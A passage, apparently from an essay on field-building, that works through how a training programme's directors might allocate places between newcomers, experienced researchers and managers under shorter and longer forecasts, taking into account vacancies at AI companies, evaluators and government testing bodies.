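With two years left, both directors give 90 places to experienced people, because few newcomers would learn to work independently in time. The director who accepts the argument for proximity sends 70 of these people to the companies or the bodies that examine those companies, and the other 20 to other independent organisations, law, policy and public communication. The director who doubts the argument still sends 40 to the companies and the bodies that examine them, since evaluators and government testers can use experienced people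 quickly, and sends the other 50 elsewhere.

The longer forecast gives the programme time to train its own future supervisors. At three juniors for each supervisor, the 30 new researchers would need ten supervisors. Some of the 15 experienced managers could take on planning and progress meetings, which would leave senior researchers more time for research. The programme would also have time to notice if it was training people for jobs that no longer existed.

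A director may have to change these plans if there are too few vacancies. Government monitoring bodies might have only about 50 to 100 openings a year worldwide, and citizenship rules exclude many applicants from most of them. If only 15 of the 30 people bound for government and evaluators can realistically get jobs there, the director should give the other 15 places to people preparing for other work, however valuable the government and evaluation work would have been.

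A director who thinks the two forecasts equally likely, and doubts the argument for proximity, might start halfway between the last two columns, with about 18 newcomers to research and 10 to operations and field-building. But if other fellowships already train 2,000 researchers a year, the programme might do better to leave most newcomers to them and give its places to experienced managers, who are useful under both forecasts and whom hardly anyone else trains. With a new intake every six months, it could change the mix as soon as employers' answers showed that it had guessed wrong.
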